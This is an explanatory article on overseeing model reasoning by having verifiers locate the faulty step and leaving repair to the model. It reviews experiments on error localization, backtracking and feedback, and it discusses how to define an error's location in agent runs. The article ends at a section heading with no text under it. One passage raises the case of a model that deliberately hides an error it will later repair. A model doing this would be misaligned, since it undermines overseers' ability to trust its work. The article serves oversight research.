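# Overseeing model reasoning by locating its errors and leaving the repair to the model

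## Why an overseer might look only for the place of the error

Error localization means identifying where a piece of reasoning goes wrong. In work on language models, the reasoning is usually a trace, the written sequence of steps or actions a model produces on the way to its answer, and the error is located by the number of the faulty step. In some experiments, language models were poor at finding errors in a trace but could often produce a better continuation once something else had picked out the faulty step. These results suggest that an overseer, the person or organisation that decides whether to accept the model's work, could ask a checker only for the number of that step and leave the rewriting to the model.

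This division of labour is appealing because so much work now needs checking. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, write that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. They expect the volume to overwhelm human review long before the work becomes too difficult for experts to understand. The general problem is called scalable oversight, which Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined as the effective use of limited human oversight in training AI models. Bowman and colleagues (2022) instead emphasised skill, writing of "supervising systems that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task". Either limited oversight or a gap in skill can make a trace hard to check. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case in which a leading laboratory uses a scalable-oversight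 protocol in production, so the evidence for any such arrangement still comes from experiments.

Mathematics gives an idea of how much there is to check. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of results (Mint, *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*). The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking (OpenAI, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) converts that very roughly into 1 to 20 million tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads and writes. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because a single wrong sign had invalidated a central argument and a construction that two other papers relied on (Infobae, *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*, 2026). Fourteen others needed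 corrections. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, went through just the manuscripts closest to his own field, of which there were thirty.

Machines can do some of this checking. Leech and colleagues count 42% of the results as having complete certificates in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. People then have to decide what to check themselves. A committee of five physicists had to decide this in November 2026 for another OpenAI proof, on the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory. The members said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page prose version, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They relied on the computer to check the formal proof and asked whether the theorem it established was the one OpenAI had announced. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum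 Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reports that the formal theorem was at first a bit too weak, and that the committee had to write stronger tests, which the submission passed.

Most traces have no formal version that a computer could check, and researchers have proposed several ways to oversee them with little human effort. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, describes debate, in which models argue for and against a claim before a human judge; recursive reward modelling, in which models trained to score work supervise one another in a hierarchy that ends in human judgement; and process reward models, which score each step of a trace. According to the survey, it is too early to rank these methods for agents in production. Oversight by location is most like a process reward model, since both assess reasoning within the trace, but it needs only one mark per trace,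 where the reasoning first fails.

### Detection, localization and repair

A short trace shows what the verifier (a person, model or program, other than the model that wrote the trace, that checks it) would and would not have to do. It comes from Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, the experiment from which the case for oversight by location starts. The task is to sort four words alphabetically: hypochlorite, ponderosa, phone, credulity. Condensed, the model's steps are these:

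1. The first letters are h (8th in the alphabet), p (16th), p (16th) and c (3rd).
2. So credulity comes first, hypochlorite next, and then ponderosa and phone in an order still to settle.
3. The second letters of those two are o (15th) and h (8th).
4. So phone comes before ponderosa, and the order is credulity, phone, ponderosa.
5. The answer is credulity, hypochlorite, phone, ponderosa.

If step 4 of a reasoning trace should contain four words but one is missing, detection means reporting that the trace has an error somewhere, and localization means reporting that the error is at step 4. Repair means rewriting step 4 with all four words and redoing whatever follows from it.

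The final answer happens to be right, because hypochlorite reappears in step 5, so a verifier who checked only the answer against a key would pass this trace. For oversight, it matters more that a reader may be able to see that a step does not follow even when nobody has the right answer, as is usual outside a test. Tyen (2024) makes this point about the method in *Can large language models identify and correct their mistakes?*. In ordinary practice, too, people sometimes locate an error without repairing it. Each of OpenAI's three withdrawn manuscripts, for example, now carries a note that explains the gap in the argument but does not repair it.

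Stating where an error is takes very little information. A trace of *n* steps has *n* + 1 possible verdicts, one for each step and one for "no error", so the verifier of the word-sorting trace picks one of six. Finding the right verdict can still take a lot of reading, because a verifier looking for the first error has to check every step before it. But he doesn't have to solve the problem again and write out the solution.

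### The experiment

Before this study, researchers had mostly treated self-correction as one ability, in which a model reviews and improves its own output. Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that, on reasoning tasks, models without outside feedback often turned right answers into wrong ones. Tyen and colleagues, at the University of Cambridge and Google Research, split the ability into finding the mistake and correcting the output, and tested each separately in a paper published in 2024.

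The dataset, BIG-Bench Mistake, contains 2,186 traces that Google's model PaLM 2 Unicorn wrote on five tasks: word sorting, tracking objects as people swap them, logical deduction, multistep arithmetic, and Dyck languages, which require closing a sequence of open brackets in the right order. For each of the first four tasks, human annotators read 300 traces, 255 with a wrong final answer and 45 with a right one. At least three annotators read each trace and stopped at the first wrong step, since later steps may be wrong only because they depend on it. The annotators had no special expertise, yet they agreed almost perfectly (Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, was between 0.979 and 0.998). A program labelled the Dyck traces.

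The labels show that mistakes in a trace and wrong answers do not always occur together. In logical deduction, 294 of the 300 traces contain a mistake but only 255 end in a wrong answer, so at least 39 of the 45 right answers came from traces with a mistake. In multistep arithmetic, by contrast, there are more wrong answers (255) than traces with a marked mistake (238). One possible cause is that the researchers removed an incorrect first step, common to all the arithmetic traces, before showing them to the annotators.

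Five models then had to name the first faulty step or say that there was none, and only an exact match counted. GPT-4 did best, with 52.87% overall when it judged one step at a time. It reached 39.80% when asked once about the whole trace.

Closer questioning produced more false alarms, in which the model flagged sound work. When GPT-4 was asked a single question about each whole Dyck trace, it passed 98.41% of the sound traces but located the mistake in only 7.37% of the faulty ones. When it reasoned at length about every step, it located 43.91% of the mistakes but passed only 13.79% of the sound traces. Tyen and colleagues attribute this to the extra calls to the model, each of which is another chance to report a mistake. If a check wrongly flags a sound step 5% of the time, and the checks are independent, a sound trace of 24 steps passes every check with probability 0.95²⁴, or about 29%.

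To test correction on its own, the researchers supplied the location from the labels. Such an oracle location stands in for a perfect verifier. Their procedure, backtracking, deletes the trace from the faulty step onward and has the model continue from what is left:

1. The model writes a trace at temperature 0. Temperature is a setting for randomness, and at 0 the model keeps to its most likely continuation.
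2. The experimenter looks up the first mistake in the labels.
3. If there is none, the trace stands. Otherwise the model receives the original prompt and the steps before the mistake, and writes the next step again at temperature 1, where its output varies more.
4. Because the model often repeats the old step, it produces eight versions, and the program picks one whose text differs from the original.
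5. The model writes the rest of the trace from the new step, again at temperature 0.

PaLM 2 Unicorn, the model that had made the mistakes, also did the rewriting. It received only a shorter trace to continue, with no indication that it had made a mistake and no description of the fault. The procedure did not check whether the new step was better than the old one.

As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure with a random location. The table shows the percentage of originally wrong answers that became right and the percentage of originally right answers that became wrong.

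| Task | Average steps | Wrong made right, true location | Wrong made right, random location | Right made wrong, true location | Right made wrong, random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 11.7 | 23.53 | 11.76 | 11.11 | 15.56 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 5.4 | 43.92 | 20.39 | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| Logical deduction | 8.3 | 36.86 | 21.57 | 11.43 | 13.33 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 5.0 | 18.04 | 10.59 | 0.00 | 8.89 |
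| Dyck languages | 24.5 | 18.06 | 5.16 | 6.82 | 15.91 |

On every task, the model corrected more wrong answers when given the true location of the error than when given a random one. Random locations are a necessary baseline because retrying from almost any step corrects some answers, especially in short traces, where a random pick often lands on the real mistake. In tracking shuffled objects, the score was 43.92 with the true location and 20.39 with a random one, a difference of 23.53 points. In multistep arithmetic, the difference was 7.45 points.

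The paper's title is stronger than these results support. Even when the model was given the exact location of the error, 56% of the wrong answers stayed wrong in the task with the best results, and about 82% did in arithmetic and Dyck languages. Part of the shortfall may come from the procedure, which allowed only one pass, so a model that made a new mistake after the cut got no further help. The researchers left repeated backtracking to later work.

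Whether the procedure pays also depends on how often the model was right to begin with. Write *A* for the original accuracy, *g* for the share of wrong answers rescued and *l* for the share of right answers lost. The new accuracy is then

*A*′ = *A*(1 − *l*) + (1 − *A*)*g*.

Tyen and colleagues report that for tracking shuffled objects, with *g* = 0.4392 and *l* = 0.0667, a model that starts at 50% accuracy ends at 68.6%, while one that starts at 99% falls to 92.8%. The break-even starting accuracy is *A* = *g*/(*g* + *l*), or about 87% here and about 68% for word sorting. These break-even points are uncertain, since a loss of 6.67% is three traces out of 45, and a model that is nearly always right may have fewer faulty traces behind its right answers than this sample did. But the loss occurred even though the error locations were all correct. A trace can contain a real mistake and still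 reach the right answer, as the word-sorting trace did, and a fresh continuation from that mistake can then reach a wrong one.

No overseer has oracle labels, so the researchers also simulated verifiers that are sometimes wrong. A verifier with 70% accuracy, for example, gave the true location 70% of the time and a wrong one otherwise. For most tasks, the percentage of wrong answers corrected overtook the percentage of right answers spoiled at an accuracy of about 60 to 70%. Comparing these percentages directly in effect assumes that the model is right half the time. If the model is usually right, the verifier must be more accurate than this for the corrections to outnumber the spoiled answers.

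A trained verifier did not reach this level. The researchers fine-tuned PaLM 2 Otter, a much smaller model than Unicorn, on the labelled mistakes of four tasks and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each task. Otter beat a prompted Unicorn on four of the five. Its highest score was 37.67% in tracking shuffled objects, against Unicorn's 18.00%, and it did slightly worse than Unicorn in logical deduction, at 6.00% against 6.67%. So some skill at finding mistakes carries over to unfamiliar tasks. But GPT-4 with step-by-step prompting was more accurate than Otter on all five.

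Tyen and colleagues say that their tasks are artificial, chosen so that nobody could dispute what counts as a mistake, and that backtracking still needs testing in realistic settings. They also say they skewed the sample towards wrong answers to make the most of the annotators' time, and did not run the method on the original, unskewed tasks. Models have since become much better at finding errors. On the same dataset, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, measured accuracies of 64.3 to 92.0%, depending on the task, for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. But recent models still struggle to identify the step that caused the failure in the long AI agent runs examined in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026).

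### From the experiment to oversight

An experiment on bracket-matching does not by itself tell an overseer how to run anything. To get from one to the other takes an argument with four premises:

1. Repair is cheap and reliable once the model has the location.
2. The location is the scarce input, the part that the model cannot supply well enough itself.
3. Outside verifiers can supply it with the effort that the overseer can afford.
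4. The overseer can then trust the repaired work.

The experiment addressed the claim about repair more directly than the others, and partly supported it. Backtracking added little work, since the model kept the sound part of its trace and needed no special prompt, but it corrected only 18 to 44% of wrong answers, which is too few to call it reliable. An overseer should test this premise first, because a better verifier will not help if the model cannot repair errors even when given their exact locations. The test should use the kind of work at issue, give the model errors whose locations are already known, and compare the results with a plain second attempt.

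The view that models have trouble locating errors was a fair reading of the evidence in 2023, but the evidence for it is weaker now. The accuracies measured for o3 are above the 60 to 70% band on four of the five tasks and within it on word sorting. But o3 was tested on PaLM 2's mistakes, and Tyen and colleagues warned that a model could perform differently on its own. The trial that tests repair can also settle the question for a given model if it includes a condition in which the model has to find the errors unaided. If the model succeeds, the overseer has less reason to pay anyone else to look for errors, unless the overseer doubts the model's own report.

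Whether outsiders can locate the error depends partly on having a definition precise enough for two verifiers to agree on, on who the verifier is, and on how a limited number of checks is divided. The near-perfect agreement among the annotators is encouraging, but the researchers had picked tasks that need no expertise. Results on harder material are mixed. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) tests models on solutions with annotated errors. The best models matched or beat human experts on several datasets, including one of medical questions, but every model fell well below the experts on problems in Lojban, a constructed language. The right verifier may therefore be another model in one field and a person in the next. Either one needs the trace of the model's reasoning. OpenAI published ten summaries of the model's reasoning for its 372 groups of mathematical results, so an outside reader can look for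 mistakes in the finished manuscripts but mostly cannot follow how the model reached the results.

The premise with the least support is that the repaired work can be trusted. The experiment counted a repair as good when the final answer matched the answer key, but an overseer with an answer key would not need this method. Without a key, backtracking guarantees only that the new step is worded differently from the old one. Someone still has to check the repair, which takes part of the effort that localization was supposed to save.

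The hard cases each challenge a different assumption. A subtle error may get past every verifier the overseer has the resources to run, so the model is never given a location. An error spread over many steps has no definite location for the overseer to return, even if the model would try to repair it. If the model has hidden an error on purpose, the overseer has less reason to trust the result, because the same model writes the repair.

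## Testing whether the model can repair an error it is shown

It takes relatively little work to test repair before adopting localization. The test needs a few hundred labelled traces once, while localization requires a verifier's attention on every trace from then on. If the model repairs errors badly, knowing where an error is gives the overseer little more than a reason to reject the trace, which detecting the error would already have provided.

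The trial has to test the model being overseen on the kind of work it will do, because repair rates varied widely even across the five tasks that Tyen and colleagues gave a single model.

### Setting up the trial

The trial needs tasks whose answers the overseer already knows, such as problems with an answer key or past work that has since proved right or wrong. It has four stages:

1. The model does the tasks. The overseer keeps every trace and sorts the traces by whether the final answer is right.
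2. People mark the faulty step in each trace that has one, including traces with right answers. Where annotators disagreed, Tyen and colleagues took the majority's label.
3. The model tries again under each of the conditions in the table, with the same number of attempts in each.
4. For each condition, the overseer counts the wrong answers that became right and the right answers that became wrong.

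| Condition | What the model receives | What the condition measures |
|---|---|---|
| Second attempt | The task again and nothing else | How many answers change on any retry |
| Bare verdict | Its old answer and a message that it is right or wrong | The value of a verdict without a location |
| Random location | The trace up to a randomly chosen step | The value of restarting partway |
| True location | The trace up to the marked step | The value of localization |
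| Own search | Its old trace and a request to find and repair any error | Whether the model needs an outside verifier |

Tyen and colleagues ran two of these conditions, the true and the random location. Their random draw could also be "no mistake", which left the trace unchanged. If the draw was uniform, this happened to about one trace in six for shuffled objects, where traces average 5.4 steps. Restarting every trace at a random step would then have repaired about 24% of wrong answers instead of 20%, so the true location's advantage was a little smaller than it looked. An overseer can avoid this problem by making the random condition restart every trace that the true condition restarts.

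On multiple-choice tasks, a model can also correct its answer by guessing, without repairing the error. If it is told that its answer to a four-option question is wrong and it guesses among the other three, it will be right a third of the time.

The counts show what a location is worth. Keep *A*, *g* and *l* from the earlier formula, with *g* and *l* taken from the true-location condition, and let *g*₀ and *l*₀ be the shares of answers rescued and lost in a control condition. The advantage of the true location over that control is

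(1 − *A*)(*g* − *g*₀) + *A*(*l*₀ − *l*).

On word sorting, a model that starts at 60% accuracy rises to 62.7% when it restarts from the true error location and falls to 55.4% when it restarts from a random one. Most of the gap between those two results comes from the damage random restarts do. A perfect verifier who read 100 traces would gain fewer than three correct answers over leaving the traces alone.

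### When repair pays

If the control is to leave the traces alone, *g*₀ = *l*₀ = 0 and the advantage simplifies to (1 − *A*)*g* − *Al*. This is positive only when *A* is below the break-even accuracy, *g*/(*g* + *l*), which was about 87% for shuffled objects and 68% for word sorting. For a model that starts at 80% accuracy, every 100 traces contain 20 wrong answers and 80 right ones. On shuffled objects, repair corrects 20 × 0.4392, or 8.8, of the wrong answers and spoils 80 × 0.0667, or 5.3, of the right ones, for a net gain of about 3.4. On word sorting, it corrects 20 × 0.2353, or 4.7, and spoils 80 × 0.1111, or 8.9, so accuracy falls by about 4 points.

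The loss rate is the weak point in this calculation because it rests on only 45 traces with right answers for each task. Its 95% confidence interval (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples) runs from 2.3 to 17.9% for shuffled objects and from 4.8 to 23.5% for word sorting. With *g* held fixed, the break-even accuracy could therefore lie between 71 and 95% for shuffled objects and between 50 and 83% for word sorting. The rescue rates are more precise because they rest on 255 traces each.

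An overseer's own trial should therefore include many more right answers than Tyen and colleagues had. Estimating a loss rate of around 7% to within three percentage points takes about 270, six times as many. Right answers are easy to collect from a model that is usually right, though someone still has to read them for mistakes.

The overseer can also lower the loss rate by leaving alone every trace that the verifier judges sound. The loss rate is the share of right-answer traces that go back to the model, multiplied by the share of those that come back wrong. In word sorting, 266 traces contained a mistake and 255 ended in a wrong answer, so at least 11 of the 45 traces with right answers contained a mistake. If the number was exactly 11, the procedure restarted 24% of the right-answer traces and spoiled 45% of those, for an overall loss rate of 11%. If it had restarted all 45 and spoiled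 them at the same rate, the break-even accuracy would have fallen from 68% to 34%. The real fall would probably be smaller, since a restart should be less likely to spoil a sound trace than a faulty one.

The results on multistep arithmetic were similar. Showing the model the true location of an error turned none of the 45 right answers wrong, while showing it a random location turned four wrong. A verifier's false alarms therefore matter more as the model improves, because more of the traces they flag already had right answers.

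### What a bare verdict achieves

Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, measured how much a model gains from being told only whether its answer was correct. Their main test was MalAlgoQA, a set of 709 mathematics questions with four options each. After the model answered, it was told whether it was right and invited to reconsider. The message did not locate any error or hint at the right answer.

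Given the bit, five models kept between 97 and 99.9% of their right answers. The few losses show that a model invited to reconsider may change a right answer even after being told it is correct. An overseer can avoid these losses by sending nothing back when an answer is right.

Wrong answers were harder to correct. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41.3% of them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37.2%, somewhat more than the 33.3% expected from guessing among the remaining options. GPT-4o matched guessing at 33.4%. Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B corrected only 17.1% and 16.8%, about half the guessing rate, so they must often have kept the answer they had just been told was wrong or switched to another wrong one. Tao and colleagues conclude that a single bit is often too little to overcome a confident wrong belief.

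Llama's accuracy still rose from 77.6% to 81.6%, even though it repaired only one wrong answer in six, because it turned only 0.1% of its right answers wrong. At these rates, repair would raise accuracy for any model that starts below about 99%. When a model repairs badly, a verifier who reliably accepts correct work can therefore matter more than one who pinpoints errors.

The same models gained almost nothing when they reconsidered without the bit, even though they changed wrong answers about 3 to 21 times as often as right ones. Right answers outnumbered wrong ones by at least three to one, so even a low rate of needless changes did a lot of damage, and many changes to wrong answers produced another wrong answer. This complicates Tyen and colleagues' diagnosis that finding the error is the bottleneck and correction is sound. On MalAlgoQA, the models could partly tell which answers were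 wrong, but the weaker ones failed to correct them.

The comparison isn't direct, though, because MalAlgoQA answers came with only a sentence or two of explanation, which left little reasoning in which to locate an error. Pointing to the error might also have helped where giving only a verdict did not. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, although Tao and colleagues found that two GPT-5 models likewise failed to gain reliably from unaided reflection.

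### What a location adds

*MMErroR* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared marking the faulty step with other kinds of help. Each question in the benchmark is about an image and comes with a chain of reasoning into which GPT-5 inserted exactly one error. Five models answered 200 of the questions with no help, then with the faulty reasoning in view, then with the faulty step marked, and finally with the type of error named instead. The table gives the percentage of right answers under the first two conditions, followed by the percentage points added by marking the step and by naming the error type.

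| Model | Question alone (%) | Faulty reasoning shown (%) | Gain from marking the step | Gain from naming the error type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 81.0 | 82.5 | +1.5 | +8.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.0 | 80.5 | +1.5 | +9.0 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 80.5 | 81.5 | +1.5 | +7.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 78.5 | 80.0 | +2.5 | +4.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 73.0 | 74.0 | +1.5 | +2.5 |

With the step marked, the models scored 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points higher than with the unmarked reasoning. That is three to five questions out of 200, too few to mean much for any one model, though all five improved. Naming the type of error added between 2.5 and 9 points, and the three strongest models gained most.

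These figures are weaker evidence about repair than they seem. The models were shown GPT-5's planted mistakes rather than their own, and they could answer about four in five questions without help, so marking the location could help only a little. A fairer measure counts only the questions a model missed when it saw the unmarked reasoning. Marking the step recovered a net 6 to 13% of those, and naming the error type recovered 10 to 46%. The first range is still below the rescue rates that Tyen and colleagues found, perhaps because they deleted the faulty step while Shi and colleagues left it in view.

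Naming the type of error probably helped because it told the model what to redo. The four types were misreading the image, misunderstanding the question, using outside knowledge wrongly and reasoning badly from correct premises. A model told that it misread the image can look again, whereas a model given only a step number has to work out what was wrong there. A verifier can write one of four labels as briefly as a step number, but choosing the label takes more understanding. Even when told that an error was present, the best model named its type correctly in only 66.65% of cases, and human experts did so in about 76 to 90%. Shi and colleagues did not test what happens when the label is wrong. An overseer whose verifiers can supply a type should add it to the trial as a further condition.

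Some results with fuller feedback are better. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports how often a revised response resolved a particular issue, with and without outside feedback about it. On 2,000 responses that the researchers had deliberately corrupted, a large model resolved 95.6% of the issues with feedback and 86.3% without it, while a small model resolved 77.9% with feedback and 42.7% without it. On 1,000 cases that were more natural, feedback raised the large model's rate from 70% to 89% and the small model's from 26% to 53%.

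So both models could use the feedback, and the small one gained more. The results without feedback matter as much to an overseer, because they limit how much a verifier can help. If the model resolves 86% of issues by itself, outside feedback can affect at most the other 14%. Resolving one issue is also an easier standard than getting the whole answer right.

*Feedback Friction* (2025) is less encouraging, as it describes models that failed to fully take in outside feedback even when it was nearly complete. The researchers ruled out several possible causes, including the model's confidence, its familiarity with the data and the complexity of the reasoning, but could not explain the failure. Changing how the model sampled its answers helped only modestly, and the researchers suggest training models to accept feedback. Until someone explains the effect, an overseer can't use a model's general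 ability to predict how well it will repair errors, which is another reason to measure repair directly.

### How much the wording matters

If a model needs more than an error's location, the verifier has to write something, and leaving the repair to the model saves less work. Yu and Gorlla (2026), in *How Much Does the Hint Matter?*, tested the wording of hints separately, though in training rather than in repair. They used GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on financial problems that depend on conventions, such as applying a landlord's vacancy loss to rents but not to income from parking and laundry.

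When the model failed a problem, a frozen copy of it received the right answer, identified the first faulty step and wrote a short critique. A program cut the trace just before that step. The copy then read the shortened trace and the critique, while the model read only the shortened trace. Training pushed the model's predictions for the next 100 tokens towards the copy's, so that the model would learn to behave as if it had read the critique.

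On 238 hard test problems, accuracy rose from 69.16% to 72.19%. When Yu and Gorlla replaced every critique with one fixed sentence, "Your mistake is conceptual", accuracy was 72.52%. Critiques from a model about six times as large did no better than the model's own. Yu and Gorlla conclude that most of the gain came from where the training applied and little from the content of the critiques.

This result is encouraging for oversight by location, but it has limits. Yu and Gorlla showed that the content of the critique was unnecessary, but they did not show that the location was necessary, because they did not train with randomly chosen steps. The fixed sentence also gave the model some information, since it named a type of error and came with a note that the reasoning up to that point was correct and that the original error had occurred at the next step. The gain is also small, and the 95%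 intervals for the original model (66.9 to 71.5%) and the trained model (70.0 to 74.4%) overlap.

### Slips and missing knowledge

Whether a model can repair an error once it is shown the location depends largely on why it went wrong. If it had everything it needed and made a slip, such as dropping a word from a list it had just read, another try from the same point may well succeed. If it lacks a fact or a method, it learns from the location only that its guess was wrong, and it has to guess again.

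Yu and Gorlla use a similar distinction to explain why their critiques made so little difference. Their model's original training had probably covered the financial conventions, but the model failed to select the right one. By contrast, HINT-SD, an earlier method for training agents that use software tools, worked much better when a stronger model wrote the feedback. Much of that feedback supplied facts that were unavailable to the agent, such as the new name of a service it was trying to call. Another possible reason Yu and Gorlla mention is that the HINT-SD agent was a much smaller model and may have been unable to locate its own errors.

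*ChemExplain* (Chen, Baker and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. The benchmark tests whether models can identify which visible feature of a molecule or reaction best explains an observed effect. A chemist sorted the wrong answers into misreadings of the structure, gaps in chemical knowledge, and misjudgements, in which the model saw the features and knew the chemistry but chose the wrong feature as the cause. The researchers then asked GPT-5.4 and a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, the questions again with expert-checked descriptions of the structure, the relevant chemistry, or both, and reran the original questions as a control. The added information corrected most of the misreadings and knowledge gaps, but most of the misjudgements remained.

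This means the model will fail to repair some errors even when the overseer locates them and supplies the missing facts. Misjudgements made up 100 of GPT-5.4's 140 errors on the 600 questions the chemist analysed.

Training on located errors had similar results in physics. Jaiswal, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Reason, Reward, Refine*, trained four small models using feedback from GPT-4o. GPT-4o was given the reference solution, found the first error in each solution, and returned feedback suited to the type of error. For a calculation error, the feedback drew on the output of a program that did the calculation correctly. For a conceptual error, it included a principle retrieved from a collection of formulas. On the 370 problems in PhysicsQA, the share of wrong answers that contained a calculation error fell sharply in three of the four models, in one case from 56.9% to 23.5%. The share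 with a conceptual error stayed above 42% in all four models and rose in two.

Conceptual errors can make up a larger share of wrong answers without becoming more common, because the total number of wrong answers fell. Of the two models, Phi 3.5 Mini went from making conceptual errors on roughly 34% of all problems to 27%, while Qwen 2.5 1.5B went from about 27% to 33%. Jaiswal and colleagues note that a model given the right principle may still apply it incorrectly. They ran each training only once and did not test the kinds of feedback separately, so the difference between calculation and conceptual errors is suggestive at best.

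During the trial, an overseer can sort errors by restarting the model many times, say 20, from the true location of the error in each wrong answer. If some restarts succeed, the error was probably a slip. If none do, the overseer adds the fact or rule that the step needed and tries again. Success then suggests that the model lacked that knowledge, and the remedy may be a reference work it can consult. If the restarts still fail, a person will probably have to do that step.

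A model that repairs the error on one restart in ten will still fail 20 times in a row about 12% of the time, so 20 failures don't prove that it can't repair the error. If one attempt in 20 succeeds, the error still isn't repairable in practice, because outside the trial nobody has the answer key to identify the good attempt. The break-even formula should therefore use the success rate of a single repair, since that is all the overseer would receive.

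The overseer should repeat the trial whenever the model changes, because the mix of errors changes too. On the same 600 questions, ChemVLM, a small model specialised in chemistry, made 100 misreadings and 150 knowledge errors, while GPT-5.4 made 10 and 30. GPT-5.4 made only 38% fewer misjudgements, so they are a much larger share of the errors it has to repair.

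## Deciding what counts as the location of an error

Testing repair requires people to mark the faulty step in each trace, and two careful readers can mark different steps. One may look for the first untrue statement and the other for the mistake that made the result wrong. An overseer has to choose between these definitions before anyone starts marking.

### Three definitions

Suppose a customer asks a purchasing agent, a model that acts through software tools, to order tiles for a floor of 6 by 4 metres. The order must include at least 10% extra for breakage and arrive within a month. The agent writes:

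1. The floor is 6 m by 4 m, and the order needs at least 10% extra.
2. The supplier's page gives a delivery time of two days, so the tiles will arrive this week.
3. The area is 6 × 4 = 24 m².
4. With 10% extra, the order has to cover 25.4 m².
5. Checking that: 10% of 24 is 2.4, so the order has to cover 26.4 m².
6. A box covers 1.5 m², and 26.4 ÷ 1.5 = 17.6.
7. That makes 17 boxes.
8. Order 17 boxes.

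The supplier's page is out of date, and delivery now takes two weeks. Seventeen boxes cover only 25.5 m², so the order falls short.

The first false step is the earliest step where the agent commits to a false claim, whether or not it affects the answer. Here it is step 2, since the tiles won't arrive this week. But the agent had no reason to doubt the page, so the first error it is responsible for is the bad sum in step 4. Neither mistake changed the outcome. The decisive step is the one whose correction would have changed the outcome, which here is step 7, where the agent rounded down instead of up.

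The decisive step is hard to define. In *TRAJDEBUG*, a study of failed agent runs, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) call a step decisive if the run would have succeeded with that step corrected, the earlier steps unchanged and every later step done correctly. Taken literally, this definition makes step 2 decisive, because an agent that does everything correctly after step 2 also rounds up in step 7. To avoid this, they tell annotators to skip mistakes that the agent later corrected or that never affected the outcome. In *MEMTRACE*, a study of the memory systems that models use, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) instead assume correct behaviour only in the operations that depend on the corrected one. The rounding doesn't depend on the delivery time, so correcting step 2 would still leave the order short.

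Harmless errors are common in real runs. In 50 failed runs, Qi and colleagues found 381 errors, or 7.6 per run, but only one decisive error in each run. The agents later repaired 62% of the others. In one 49-step airline booking, an agent searched for flights at step 9 without applying the passenger's preferred hours, but still found a suitable flight. The decisive error came at step 25, when the agent offered to upgrade only the outbound flight, although the airline required the same cabin on every flight.

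Models that look for the first mistake often miss the step that caused the failure. According to *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), between 63 and 91% of first-mistake labels, depending on the model, fell either after the cause of the failure or on a step that had not lowered the agent's estimated chance of success.

### Choosing a definition for the purpose

For repair, the best place to restart is the decisive step. Backtracking from step 7 keeps the correct area and division, so the agent only has to redo the rounding. Backtracking from step 2 discards three sound steps and gives the agent new chances to go wrong, and the agent will probably read the same page and repeat the same claim.

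To identify the decisive step, a verifier needs to know whether the outcome is right, and an overseer often can't tell. Even with an answer key, picking out the decisive step takes judgement. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, labelled 237 solutions that three models had written to 79 hard physics questions. They had reference answers but marked the first false step, to avoid a second, less reliable judgement about which step was most responsible for the final answer. In 24 of the solutions, the answer was right despite an error, so there was no decisive step to find.

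A verifier without an answer key can approximate the decisive step by marking the earliest false step that a later step or the answer still relies on. In the tile trace, nothing relies on the delivery date and the agent replaced the figure of 25.4, so the verifier skips steps 2 and 4 and marks step 7. This takes more judgement than finding the first false step, but the verifier needs only the trace.

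The first false step is the better label for training a process reward model because every step before it is sound, which isn't guaranteed for the steps before a decisive error. *CatchBench* (2026) draws this contrast between two sets of test cases: ProcessBench, which marks the earliest error in mathematical solutions, and Who&When, which marks the decisive error in agent runs that may contain other poor steps. If a trainer treated every step before the decisive one as sound, the model would learn that 24 plus 10% is 25.4. Someone training the purchasing agent should also leave step 2 unpenalised, since the agent read the page correctly.

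To assign responsibility, an investigator has to separate the agent's mistakes from everyone else's. If the supplier's page had wrongly listed each box as covering 2 m², the agent would have ordered too few boxes even with perfect arithmetic. The decisive step would be the one that used this figure, but the supplier would be at fault. Qi and colleagues have a separate category for cases like this, where the agent acts reasonably and its environment responds abnormally. An investigator should record both the agent's earliest mistake and the decisive step, because that mistake may be unrelated to the loss.

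### Cutting a trace into steps

How someone divides a trace into steps can determine whether an error is labeled at all. If steps 4 and 5 of the tile trace were a single step, that step would end with the right figure, and the labels would not show the agent's bad sum.

Yeadon and colleagues prompted the models to divide their own work into numbered steps, with one logical operation in each, and the annotators kept that numbering. Agents produce less orderly records, so someone else usually has to choose the unit. In *CodeTracer*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) divided coding runs by executed command, which let them compare agents built on four frameworks.

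Some records contain steps within steps. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026), which describes a labelling tool, gives the example of a coordinating agent that asked a worker agent whether Bill McCutcheon was an actor. The worker correctly answered yes, but had called him a software engineer in its reasoning. An annotator who treats each message between the agents as a step finds nothing wrong, while one who divides the worker's reasoning into smaller steps finds the error. The tool leaves a larger step unselected when it contains smaller ones, so that nobody labels the same text twice.

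Repair takes less work when steps are small, because backtracking discards less of the sound reasoning, but annotators then have more neighbouring steps to disagree about. A workable step is one claim or action that a reader could judge by itself.

### Exploration, gaps and repaired errors

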